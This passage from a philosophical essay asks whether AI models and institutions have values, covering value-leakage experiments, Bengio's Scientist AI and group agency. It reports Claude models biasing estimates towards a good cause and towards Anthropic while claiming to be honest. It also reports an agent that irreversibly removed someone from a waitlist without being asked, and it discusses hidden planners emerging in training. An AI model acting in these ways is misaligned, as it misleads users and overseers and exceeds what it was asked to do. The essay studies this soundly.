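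Because the benchmark concerns the user's values, it cannot show whether a model has preferences of its own. It is more relevant to whether developers can give a model values by rewarding the answers that people choose. If raters preferred answers that were both honest and polite, a chatbot might learn only to be polite. But the benchmark used examples in a prompt, and training on millions of ratings may work differently.

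The same method could also help the behavioural view deal with the case of the delivery robot that had only delivered to red doors. A researcher who suspects that a model values honesty could identify the features that usually accompany its honest answers, then test it on questions where those features and honesty favour different answers, to see which the model follows.

### Preferences that affect other work

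The strongest evidence that a preference guides behaviour would be that it affects a task where the user wants it to have no influence. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for such effects. In one experiment, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. She mentions a bet with a friend under which they will give money to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain number and to a bad cause if it isn't. In other trials, the two causes are swapped.

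The researchers set the number at the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should help the good cause half the time. They measured bias as:

$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of estimates that help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90 per cent of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which corresponds to 58 per cent.

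In one trial, the good cause would win if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate under 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude started at 54 million and revised its figure down to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying that its estimate was honest. Qwen models, by contrast, often stated openly that they were aiming for the good cause. In Gary Watson's terms, Claude claims in its reasoning to value honesty, but something else seems to motivate it.

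The bias may come from a tendency to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to win. In a version where the estimate decided only whether the user or her friend chose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly than in the original. A tendency to please therefore explains some of the bias in Claude, but perhaps not all of it.

This explanation fits other experiments less well. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its own maker, Google. The preference for Anthropic, if it is one, seems to belong to the assistant character, which sometimes mentions in its reasoning that it works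 for Anthropic.

The researchers also asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to pick at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Their stated preferences therefore helped predict their choices in other conversations, even though the user had asked for a random choice.

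In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also measured effort, and found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. We also use effort to judge what people value. We doubted that the man who never gave up a cigarette valued his health, but we would be more inclined to believe he did if he got up early to run.

If values require preferences, these experiments are better evidence than the forced choices, because here a ranking seems to affect what the model does. They also weaken the objection that a chatbot just does what its latest instructions suggest, since the users asked for accurate estimates and random picks. But instructions still had a large effect, as adding the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude website often greatly reduced the bias in the giraffe experiment.

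Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models pursue the same values in every context. On the behavioural view, we should therefore attribute only a limited tendency to the models, such as favouring Anthropic when judging its prospects, until we know how far it extends. On the view that people can build values into things, the results mostly show a failure to do so, since Claude's developers want it to be honest and in these tasks it often isn't. Its bias towards Anthropic is an embodied value only if somebody intended it.

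### The claim that models have a value core

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) confidently conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that language models have values. They define a model's values as the latent, stable structure of preferences behind its judgements in different contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, scoring both on ten scales for values such as security, power and tradition.

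Most models' answers clustered near or beyond the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of the people in any one country. The researchers conclude that training has condensed human values into a narrow core, and compare the process to crystallisation.

The comparison with countries is misleading, however, because it compares differences between people with differences between repeated answers from the same network. If we asked one Norwegian the same questions thousands of times, her answers would also vary less than the answers of Norwegians as a whole.

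The evidence that the core resists change is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues support this claim partly with a test in which models predicted which emoji went with a tweet. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o repeated the same answer much more often than they were right. That shows a persistent mistake, but a model can make one without valuing anything.

Other results in the paper are evidence against this. Describing social pressure or asking for reasoning changed the models' answers, and successive versions of the same model had different profiles. In two small models, each tested on ten values, rewriting the prompt caused a substantial shift in 13 of the 20 cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the network, the situation and the reasoning as joint causes of each answer, and a formula that combines all three explains on average 60 per cent of the variation. The formula is useful on the behavioural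 view, but much of its success comes from knowing the circumstances. It supports the modest claim that models have typical ways of answering questions about values. To establish that they have preferences, we would also need evidence that these answers guide what the models do, which a questionnaire can't provide.

The paper is more useful on the question of whether developers build values in. The researchers compared networks that had only learned to predict text with versions of the same networks trained further to follow instructions, which is close to the comparison we wanted for the honest chatbot. The further training made the answers more uniform and moved their average, so developers do change how a model answers questions about values. But it moved some families of models towards typical human answers and others in quite different directions. To decide whether a model embodies the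 value its developers intended, we would still have to compare the direction of the change with that intention.

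## AI systems designed to have no preferences

In the giraffe experiment, Claude models skewed their estimates to help a good cause, which a forecaster with no preferences would have no reason to do. Vladimir Nesov thought it plausible that some very capable systems would lack preferences. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, hopes to build such a system.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and forecast events without trying to change them. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's organisation LawZero, states the underlying idea that understanding the world, however deeply, is separate from preferring that it turn out one way.

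### Which conditions for agency the design restricts

According to Bengio and colleagues, agency rests on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the things a system can do in the world. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has none, because she can't move or speak. Goal-directedness is a drive towards some outcomes rather than others. The researchers argue that an AI system would need all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would be enough to prevent it. Scientist AI keeps intelligence but restricts both of the others, in case one restriction fails.

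The designers let the system output only probabilities, to limit what it can do. Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. The system would still influence the world, because people would act on its answers.

The researchers count a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not. They add that a classifier has a preference if its makers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. This seems too broad. A hospital might have a program treat a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the program would then flag more scans. That weighting reflects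 the doctors' preference, and the program need not have one of its own. But a broad definition does little harm in a safety plan, since it only makes the designers exclude more systems.

### How a world model and an inference machine divide the work

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that would explain the data, in terms of causes and effects, and the inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The probability of a theory $T$ given the data $D$ depends on how well it fits and how briefly it can be stated:

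$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

Here $L(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits, so each additional bit halves its starting probability. To find the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, we average over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose two theories fit the trials of a new drug equally well, but one takes three more bits to state. The longer theory is then one eighth as probable as the shorter one, so their probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9. If the longer theory predicts a 45 per cent chance of kidney damage and the shorter one predicts none, the overall chance is 5 per cent. A network trained in the usual way might rely on only the shorter theory and output a risk of zero.

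Nobody could add up every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the sum. It can learn partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. They concede that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on narrow subjects with short theories.

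The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions. An agent that pursues a goal over time needs somewhere to keep track of it, and the designers want to avoid providing that.

### Training that ignores consequences

In June 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned the plan into a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

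A language model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the wants people express in it. The researchers would therefore start by labelling almost every training text as something that somebody said. For example, the predictor would learn from the record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", rather than from the sentence alone. It must separately estimate, from all the evidence, whether the statement is true. Similarly, it would have to explain a novelist's plea not to be forgotten as evidence about the novelist, rather than continue the plea. The researchers set out what this labelling must achieve, but don't provide a program that does it.

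Next they fix what counts as success. If $P_n$ stands for the correct probabilities, given a fixed dataset of $n$ records and a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing any data), then the training score $J$ of a predictor $Q$ must satisfy:

$$J(Q) = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad Q = P_n$$

Training adjusts the predictor to lower its score, using only the dataset and the prior. It may not reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. For example, the developers may not release ten versions, wait a year and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that version's forecasts could have made events easier to predict. They may add the outcomes to a later predictor's dataset as ordinary observations.

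The new method might prevent preferences from forming. The chatbot that flattered the novelist learned to do so because raters rewarded compliments. The new method does not score answers by their effect on the reader, so a tendency to please would not be rewarded and could arise only by accident.

Bengio and colleagues also define "consequence-invariance" mathematically. Imagine relabelling the possible futures, without changing the past, so that every future swaps places with one that the prior makes equally likely. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers survive every such relabelling $\sigma$:

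$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. If a predictor publishes a forecast between 25 and 75 per cent that the counter will move right, that forecast becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the counter through its choice of forecast without ever being wrong. But left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that forecasts 70 per cent when the counter is at 3 must forecast 30 per cent when it is at −3. It can't steer the counter to 5 from every position, because that would require pushing it right at both 3 and −3.

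However, the same predictor could forecast 30 per cent at 3 and 70 per cent at −3, which would keep pushing the counter back towards 0. The researchers acknowledge that invariance rules out favouring one of two mirror-image outcomes but still allows a system to favour the middle. They also require only the training process to be invariant, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

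### A forecast that would change the event

A forecast can be accurate only because somebody published it. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm. If a respected forecaster publishes any figure above 30 per cent, they will rush to withdraw their money, and the chance will rise to 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but the condition for a consistent forecast comes from Bengio and colleagues:

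$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the bank's failure, $x$ is what we know about the bank, and the "do" term means someone publishes the figure $q$. Only forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent are consistent. A published forecast of 20 per cent, for example, would be inconsistent because customers would stay calm and the real chance of failure would be 5 per cent.

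A forecaster that wanted good scores for its published forecasts would have a reason to choose 99. A common scoring rule gives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. The average penalty would be about 0.20 for the calm forecast and 0.06 for the alarming one, because a bank almost certain to fail is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that an AI system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

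The predictor in Scientist AI would only estimate what would follow from publishing each figure, leaving the choice to a surrounding program called a scaffold. The scaffold would pick a figure by a rule that people have written and can inspect, such as choosing the consistent forecast that does the least harm. That rule would select 5 per cent, and the preference for the bank's survival would belong to whoever wrote the rule.

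Sometimes any forecast the scaffold publishes will be wrong because people react to it. Suppose a road has an 80 per cent chance of a traffic jam, but if the published figure is 50 per cent or more, enough drivers will take another route to reduce the chance to 20 per cent. The scaffold could publish 50 per cent, which has the smallest possible error at 30 points, or publish nothing.

The 2025 proposal had suggested another solution, predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The forecast has no influence in that scenario, and for the road the answer is 80 per cent. But drivers who read this figure would find the road fairly clear, so a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will see it can mislead people who do.

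### What the safety theorem proves

*Safety from Honesty* is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. To be dangerous despite this check, a predictor would have to underestimate that risk repeatedly.

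The proof sorts predictors into bands with similar training scores. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by a factor $C$ of at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that $C$ is limited. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can directly compute either the initial share or $C$. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

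To show why $R$ might be tiny, the researchers imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 mistaken approvals for each of them. If each mistake had a probability of 1 in 100 and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The researchers call this illustrative and rightly do not assume independence, since a network's mistakes are often related. A predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation might wrongly approve it 10,000 times.

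The argument also assumes that the prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody selected them to bring about some outcome. It further assumes that the predictor, even if perfectly honest, knows enough to recognise the relevant dangers, and that many individually harmless answers will not add up to a disaster.

The theorem also concerns harm rather than preferences. A predictor that slightly inflated its estimates to help a charity would have something like a preference, but it would count as dangerous only if it caused the specified harm. The main reason to think the predictor would have no preferences is therefore that it gets no reward for favouring an outcome.

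### Whether preferences could emerge in training

A system can acquire a goal that nobody rewarded directly. For example, a network might become good at prediction by developing an internal planner, which then starts to pursue its own ends. In a LessWrong thread with the same title as the paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic of the 2025 proposal said that its distinctions between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning break down at high levels. Someone replied that the more the training signal depends on outcomes, the more likely a dangerous agent is to emerge. This is sensible, but it supports only the claim that Scientist AI would be safer than systems trained on outcomes.

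Bengio and colleagues gave a further reason to expect no hidden goals. A theory that contained instructions for a secret agent would be longer, and ten additional bits would make it 1,024 times less probable before considering the data. It would probably fit the data worse too. This makes an agent less likely to be part of the best explanation of the data, but a planner could also form in the network that approximates the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2026 and replied that such a planner would either show up in the explanations that the system must give in ordinary language or have to distort many predictions in a coordinated way, which training would penalise. They accepted that a network might contain beliefs that it never expresses in words.

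Developers could also reintroduce selection through their choice of which designs to keep. A company might train each predictor without regard to consequences but keep the designs whose forecasts had pleased its customers. After enough generations, this could produce a predictor that flatters them. Bengio and colleagues' definition of consequence-invariant training rules this out too, because it doesn't let the results of deployment shape the selection of later predictors. But a company that wanted satisfied customers would be tempted to break the rule, and it could do so without changing any training code.

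The full design requires training from scratch, but the 2025 plan is to first adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. If that model already favours some outcomes, the guardrail may too.

### A predictor inside a program that acts

People can build an agent around a predictor even if the predictor has no preferences. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and includes the results in the next query. The predictor needs no memory because the program stores the earlier results.

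Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a more benign arrangement in which a scaffold with the goal of keeping software secure proposes to install a patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold installs it only if these probabilities meet limits that people have set. The combined system is an agent because it selects actions for their effects, but its goal is written where an auditor can read it.

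This answers the objection as far as the predictor is concerned. A predictor doesn't acquire aims by being part of a system that has them, just as an excellent map doesn't acquire the aims of the army using it. So we can't conclude that a product has no preferences just because its most intelligent part has none.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, raises a related worry, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. The designers can reply that the predictor estimates whether a plan would work without recommending it, and that a guardrail could withhold the plan if it seemed dangerous. But if the correct answer is that an agent would probably find a cure, many people will want to build one, whether or not the predictor has preferences.

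### Whether agents will outcompete tools

The dispute over whether to build tools or agents is older than Scientist AI. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems which only inform people would lose to systems that act. Agents would be more useful, because they wouldn't have to wait for a human to approve each step. They would also become more intelligent, because they could choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

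The commercial half of this prediction has held up well. Lu and Bengio observe that AI is moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work out how to achieve a given goal. They also report a case that shows both the appeal and the trouble of such agents. An Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for this and told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't.

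The popularity of agents is weak evidence about what a tool could do, because it reflects what companies choose to build. Scientist AI might also be adopted even if it doesn't outperform agents, since companies could use it to check them. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, the near-term plan is to use it as a guardrail, and the longer-term plan is to use the predictor as part of an agent. Wiblin adds that LawZero has raised about $35 million, but that training the system from scratch at full scale would be expensive.

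Branwen's claim about intelligence is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases and run calculations without changing the predictor. The 2025 proposal also includes a separate generator, trained to suggest experiments that are likely to settle the most uncertainty between theories, which people would then carry out. But a generator that picks experiments for what they will reveal is choosing its outputs for their expected effects, at least in a small way. The researchers recognize the risk and warn against a system that tampers with its sources of information. A tool that investigates the world is therefore partway to being an agent, so the system as a whole probably couldn't be capable without having preferences, even if the predictor could.

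### Whether caring about accuracy is a value

Caring about accuracy is a value in people, such as a historian who spends a week checking a date that no reader would question. A predictor trained to be accurate might seem to share that value. If it does, nobody could build a capable predictor that has no values.

On the view that values require preferences, a system can be accurate without valuing accuracy. In the bank example, a forecaster that preferred to be accurate would prefer the world in which its forecasts score well, and so would have a reason to cause the panic. The disinterested predictor would give accurate estimates for both worlds and prefer neither. If training works as its designers intend, the predictor has no values on this view. If it began distorting its estimates so that the scaffold published 99 per cent, that would be evidence that it had acquired a value.

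The behavioural view gives a less clear answer. A simple rain forecaster reliably fits the goal of accuracy but wouldn't adapt if its forecasts began to affect the weather. Scientist AI with its scaffold would adapt. If it learnt that the bank's customers had become harder to frighten, it would stop treating 99 per cent as a consistent forecast. Since it adjusts what it publishes to keep its forecast right, we can say that the whole system values accuracy to a modest degree. But it would not ask for better data or calm the customers to make its forecast come true, as we might expect of someone who cared a great deal about accuracy.

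If people can build values into things that have no preferences, accuracy is clearly a value that Scientist AI is meant to embody. It is only an intended value for now, because nobody has shown that the full design works. The designers also intend the predictor to be impartial, and having no preferences is part of that impartiality. Similarly, the makers of a lottery drum make it fair by ensuring that it favours no ticket.

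## Whether institutions have values of their own

Someone who says that a lottery values fairness may mean its rules or the committee that runs it. The difference matters because only the committee could plausibly have preferences. The committee can decide to move the draw to a Sunday or refuse to pay a winner whose ticket looks forged, while the drum and the rule that the first ticket drawn wins the car decide nothing.

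The word "court" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the procedures for appointing judges and hearing appeals, which are an institution, or the three judges who hear a case and reach a verdict, who are an organisation at least while they sit together. The procedures may embody fairness, but only the judges sitting together could prefer fairness.

### Groups that act as agents

A group can act together without being an agent. Philip Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can save the child alone, so they form a chain and do it together. Nothing about the group itself determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead, and we can only guess what plan such helpful people would have come up with.

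A bakery chain has directors, meetings and a way of resolving disagreements. There is a fact, though perhaps a vague one, about how the chain would respond if the price of flour doubled, and there would still be one after half the directors had retired. Pettit thinks a group must be able to pursue its purposes flexibly in this way to count as an agent. Its members must also knowingly play their parts, though not necessarily gladly. A baker who took the job to avoid going hungry is still part of the agent, so the chain could aim at fair wages even if many of its staff had never thought about them.

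Pettit developed this account with Christian List in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), List defines an agent as a system that has beliefs and desires and can act on them. He identifies beliefs and desires by what they do. A desire, for example, is whatever state of the system specifies a target and guides the system's actions towards it. In a company, that state might consist of a board resolution, a budget and the habits of a dozen managers.

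The definition is deliberately minimal, and List doesn't mind that a thermostat might satisfy it. His argument can therefore show that companies have preferences in roughly the behavioural view's sense, but not that they care about anything in Harry Frankfurt's sense, or that they would grieve for what they value, as Samuel Scheffler's gardener would for her pear tree.

List asks for more evidence of agency in groups than in individual people. We presume that a person is an agent even when she behaves oddly, but we don't presume this of a crowd. The best explanation of a stampede is that many frightened people got in one another's way, so it would be a mistake to call the crowd an irrational agent. A company can occasionally contradict itself and still be an agent, as the lecturer with circular preferences was. But if its behaviour fits no set of beliefs and desires, we should conclude that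 it is not an agent.

### Three judges and a contract

A sceptic can accept that companies behave in organised ways and still think a group's attitudes are just its members' attitudes added up. List and Pettit's main argument against this is the discursive dilemma, in which a group reaches inconsistent conclusions by majority vote even though each member's views are consistent.

Suppose a café sues a supplier. By law, the supplier is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the supplier broke it. Three judges hear the case and disagree as follows.

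| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the supplier break its terms? | Is the supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But the majority view is that there was a contract, that the supplier broke it, and that the supplier is not liable, a legally impossible combination. If each judge were equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, independently, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent.

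An opinion poll can report all three majorities, since nobody expects a sample of the public to be consistent. A court has to give a verdict and reasons that support it, so it must go against the majority of its judges on at least one question. If it votes on the contract and the breach and derives liability from them, it finds the supplier liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. If it votes on liability directly, it finds for the supplier, but then it must deny either the contract or the breach, and a majority believes in both.

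A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. The rule the sceptic has in mind fixes the court's view on each question $p$ from the judges' views on that same question:

$$G(p) = f\big(A_1(p), A_2(p), A_3(p)\big)$$

Here $G(p)$ is the group's view, and $A_1(p)$, $A_2(p)$ and $A_3(p)$ are the judges' views. List reports that, except in special cases, no rule of this kind can guarantee consistent and complete views on connected questions. One exception is to always adopt the first judge's view, which ignores the other two judges. In general, a consistent group's view on liability must also depend on its members' views on other questions.

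The gap can be even wider. Suppose there is a third condition, that the café sued in time, and each judge thinks a different one of the three fails. Every condition then passes by two votes to one. A court that votes condition by condition will find the supplier liable, even though all three judges believe he isn't.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Two of a bakery's three directors think it should correct any unfair wage before buying new ovens, and two think its current wages are unfair, but only one thinks both. If the board votes on each question separately and follows the results, the bakery will raise wages, even though most of its directors would rather buy the ovens.

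### What "the court values fairness" can mean

List distinguishes three kinds of attitude that people ascribe to groups. One is the aggregate attitude, which is a summary of what the members individually think. If most of the judges on a court value fairness, the court values it in aggregate. The result depends on the method of summary. If three judges rate the importance of fairness at 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 (invented figures), their median rating is 9 but their mean is 7, and nothing further determines which rating is the court's.

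Statements about what a market believes or wants are usually shorthand for what the people in it do or want. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, which List uses as an example, people could buy a bet that paid one dollar if the Democratic candidate won. A risk-neutral trader who thought this 60 per cent likely would pay up to 60 cents. We can therefore read the price as the market's degree of confidence, but it only summarises what the traders did. The price of wheat likewise reflects how much people want wheat, and we don't need to suppose that the market itself wants any.

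An attitude is common in a group when all the members hold it, believe that the others hold it, believe that the others believe they hold it, and so on. Common attitudes help people act together. If each judge values fairness and counts on the others to do so, a judge who owns shares in the supplier can withdraw from the case without fearing that her colleagues will take advantage of her absence.

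People can also be wrong about what they have in common. In a 1968 survey, most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Suppose each judge has become cynical but assumes that the others are still devoted to fairness, and so gives everyone a careful hearing. For years, someone could predict the court's conduct well by assuming that it valued fairness. List expects such arrangements to be fragile, and this one might end if a single judge admitted to being cynical.

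Finally, a corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what it does. List thinks the United States Supreme Court arguably has such attitudes, as do companies, universities and states. A corporate attitude need not match what most members think, and most may never have considered the matter. For example, a state can act through its intelligence services on beliefs its citizens have never considered.

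These distinctions help with the case of the bakery chain that stops paying fair wages while everyone in it still believes in them. The aggregate attitude hasn't changed, and perhaps the common attitude hasn't either. If the board has adopted a policy of paying as little as it can, the corporate attitude has changed, and the organisation's values have drifted. If the chain has run out of money, its values may all be unchanged.

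### Whether group agents are fictions

Kirk Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) gives a deflationary account on which talk of a company's beliefs and aims can be true even if no corporate mind exists. He starts from functions that things have only because people collectively accept that they have them, such as a banknote's function as money. Some of these functions belong to roles, and people carry them out partly through their own intentional actions. For example, a cashier has to take the money herself.

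When the bakery "decides" to open a second shop, some people vote as directors, others sign a lease in their own roles, and everyone concerned accepts that this is how the bakery opens a shop. Since roles outlast the people who fill them, the bakery can keep paying a pension that no current director would have agreed to. All the minds involved belong to people, even though the bakery may seem to have one of its own.

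Pettit had already defended the opposite view in 2014. *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* rejects three claims about group agents, namely that talk of them is only a metaphor, that their agency really belongs to one or more individuals, and that a theory of society could do without them. The discursive dilemma is most useful against the first two. "The court holds the supplier liable" can't be a figure of speech for what most of the judges think, because most of them think it isn't liable. The verdict also need not match any one judge's reasoning.

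But Ludwig can accept this. The judges agreed to a procedure, and that procedure produced the verdict. We can explain everything by citing the judges, their roles and the procedure. The dispute is then about whether this explanation loses anything by leaving out the group agent.

Lars Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) challenges List and Pettit's realism. In another paper, Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict what they do, because members interact strategically. Suppose, for example, that the second of the three judges believes there was a contract but wants the supplier to win. If she votes sincerely, the court will find a contract and a breach, and the supplier will lose. If she votes that there was no contract, she and the third judge will outvote the first, and the supplier will win. Someone who knew what each judge wanted would predict this verdict correctly,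 but someone who relied on the judges' sincere opinions and the court's procedure would not.

Whether an institution has values of its own seems to me a matter of degree, as we would expect on the behavioural view. Some boards are little more than a set of rival factions, and we predict their decisions best by counting votes. But a lawyer who advises a client about a court usually knows its past decisions much better than its judges' private wishes. If the court tries hard to be consistent with those decisions, it makes sense for her to treat it as a single agent, even if someone with complete knowledge of the judges would not need to.

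Neither side has shown that an organisation minds what happens to it. *Group Agency* argues that we should grant groups legal rights and responsibilities, though more limited rights than individuals have, and *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) objects to its account of why granting them is valuable. Rights can be useful even if an organisation doesn't mind what happens to it, since a bakery that can own an oven and be sued is easier to deal with. Few people would think the directors had wronged the bakery itself if they voted to give up on fair wages, though they might have wronged the people who work there.

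### Organisations that people value for themselves

The sociologist Philip Selznick was interested in how people come to value an organisation, which they can do even if it has no mind. He wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". According to AcaWiki's summary of his 1957 book *Leadership in administration*, his test was expendability, or whether people would discard the organisation once it became less efficient. Parents may fight to keep a village school open even if a larger school nearby would teach their children equally well. Selznick used "institution" for organisations like this school, a narrower meaning than a system of rules and roles.

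People's attachment to an organisation can protect its purpose, but it can also give them a reason to sacrifice that purpose so that the organisation survives. Selznick's best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the United States Congress set up in 1933 to build electricity and navigation works in a poor region. In *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, Besharov and Khurana (2012) retell how the TVA chose to run its agricultural programme through local agencies. This seemingly administrative choice won over powerful local and national groups, whose support kept the TVA alive while it developed its main work in electric power. But it also led the TVA to defend the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and to oppose conservation policies it was supposed to promote.

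This could have happened without anyone at the TVA ceasing to believe in conservation. Its leaders made a concession that gained them allies, and they then had to respect those allies' interests. In List's terms, a corporate attitude could have reversed while the aggregate attitude stayed the same. Selznick concluded that leaders have to protect an organisation's values deliberately. That seems right, although the TVA's leaders could have answered that the authority couldn't conserve anything if Congress dissolved it.

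### Metrics and rules that take over

Outside measurements, like outside allies, can be a source of change. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes what happens when someone with rich or still unformed values takes on a simpler version from outside, without adapting it, and lets it dominate her decisions. For example, a couple on holiday in Europe skip the opera because going would leave them short of their daily step count. But someone can use a step counter and still be in charge of her own values if she asks every few months whether counting steps makes her feel better and is ready to give it up.

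Groups can be captured too, though it can be hard to tell capture from pressure. Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The schools used to have different missions, and some existed largely to serve poor local communities. Then the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking them, mostly by their new students' marks and test scores and by how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and promptly lost donations and applicants. Most schools reoriented towards the rankings.

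Nguyen notes that although the schools' goals changed, their administrators may have kept the same values and merely responded to incentives. Many prospective students, by contrast, seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. We could tell these cases apart by removing the reward. If donors and applicants stopped reading the magazine, a dean who had pursued a high ranking only for the reward would go back to serving the neighbourhood, while one who had come to value the ranking itself would still want it.

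The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, comes closer to a test of this kind. Its committee published it with a long report on how much the index simplified. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, although it brought no concrete reward. This is better evidence of capture than the law schools provide, but prestige may be a reward in itself, and a minister might pursue it without confusing it with her citizens' health.

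Capture can also leave an organisation's stated values unchanged. Nguyen calls this application capture. The bakery chain might keep declaring its commitment to fair wages, but start to judge fairness only by whether it pays the regional average. If other employers cut their wages, the chain could do the same without anyone on the board noticing a change of values, and comparing its mission statements over time would not reveal the drift.

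An organisation's own rules can have a similar effect. Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, calls this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He thinks it results from the same things that make bureaucracies work well. An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. The staff gradually come to value the rules for their own sake rather than for what they achieve, and they apply them in unforeseen cases even when this defeats the rules' purpose.

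Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen, and citizenship required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went as a valued member of an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag.

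The case is less clear than Merton suggests. The bureau of naturalization explained that treating Byrd's base as American soil would mean taking a position on an international question over which it had no authority. An official might sensibly want to leave such questions to diplomats, and might have refused Balchen for that reason rather than from an excessive love of rules. To identify displacement, we need to know whether the officials would have welcomed or resented a lawful way to help him.

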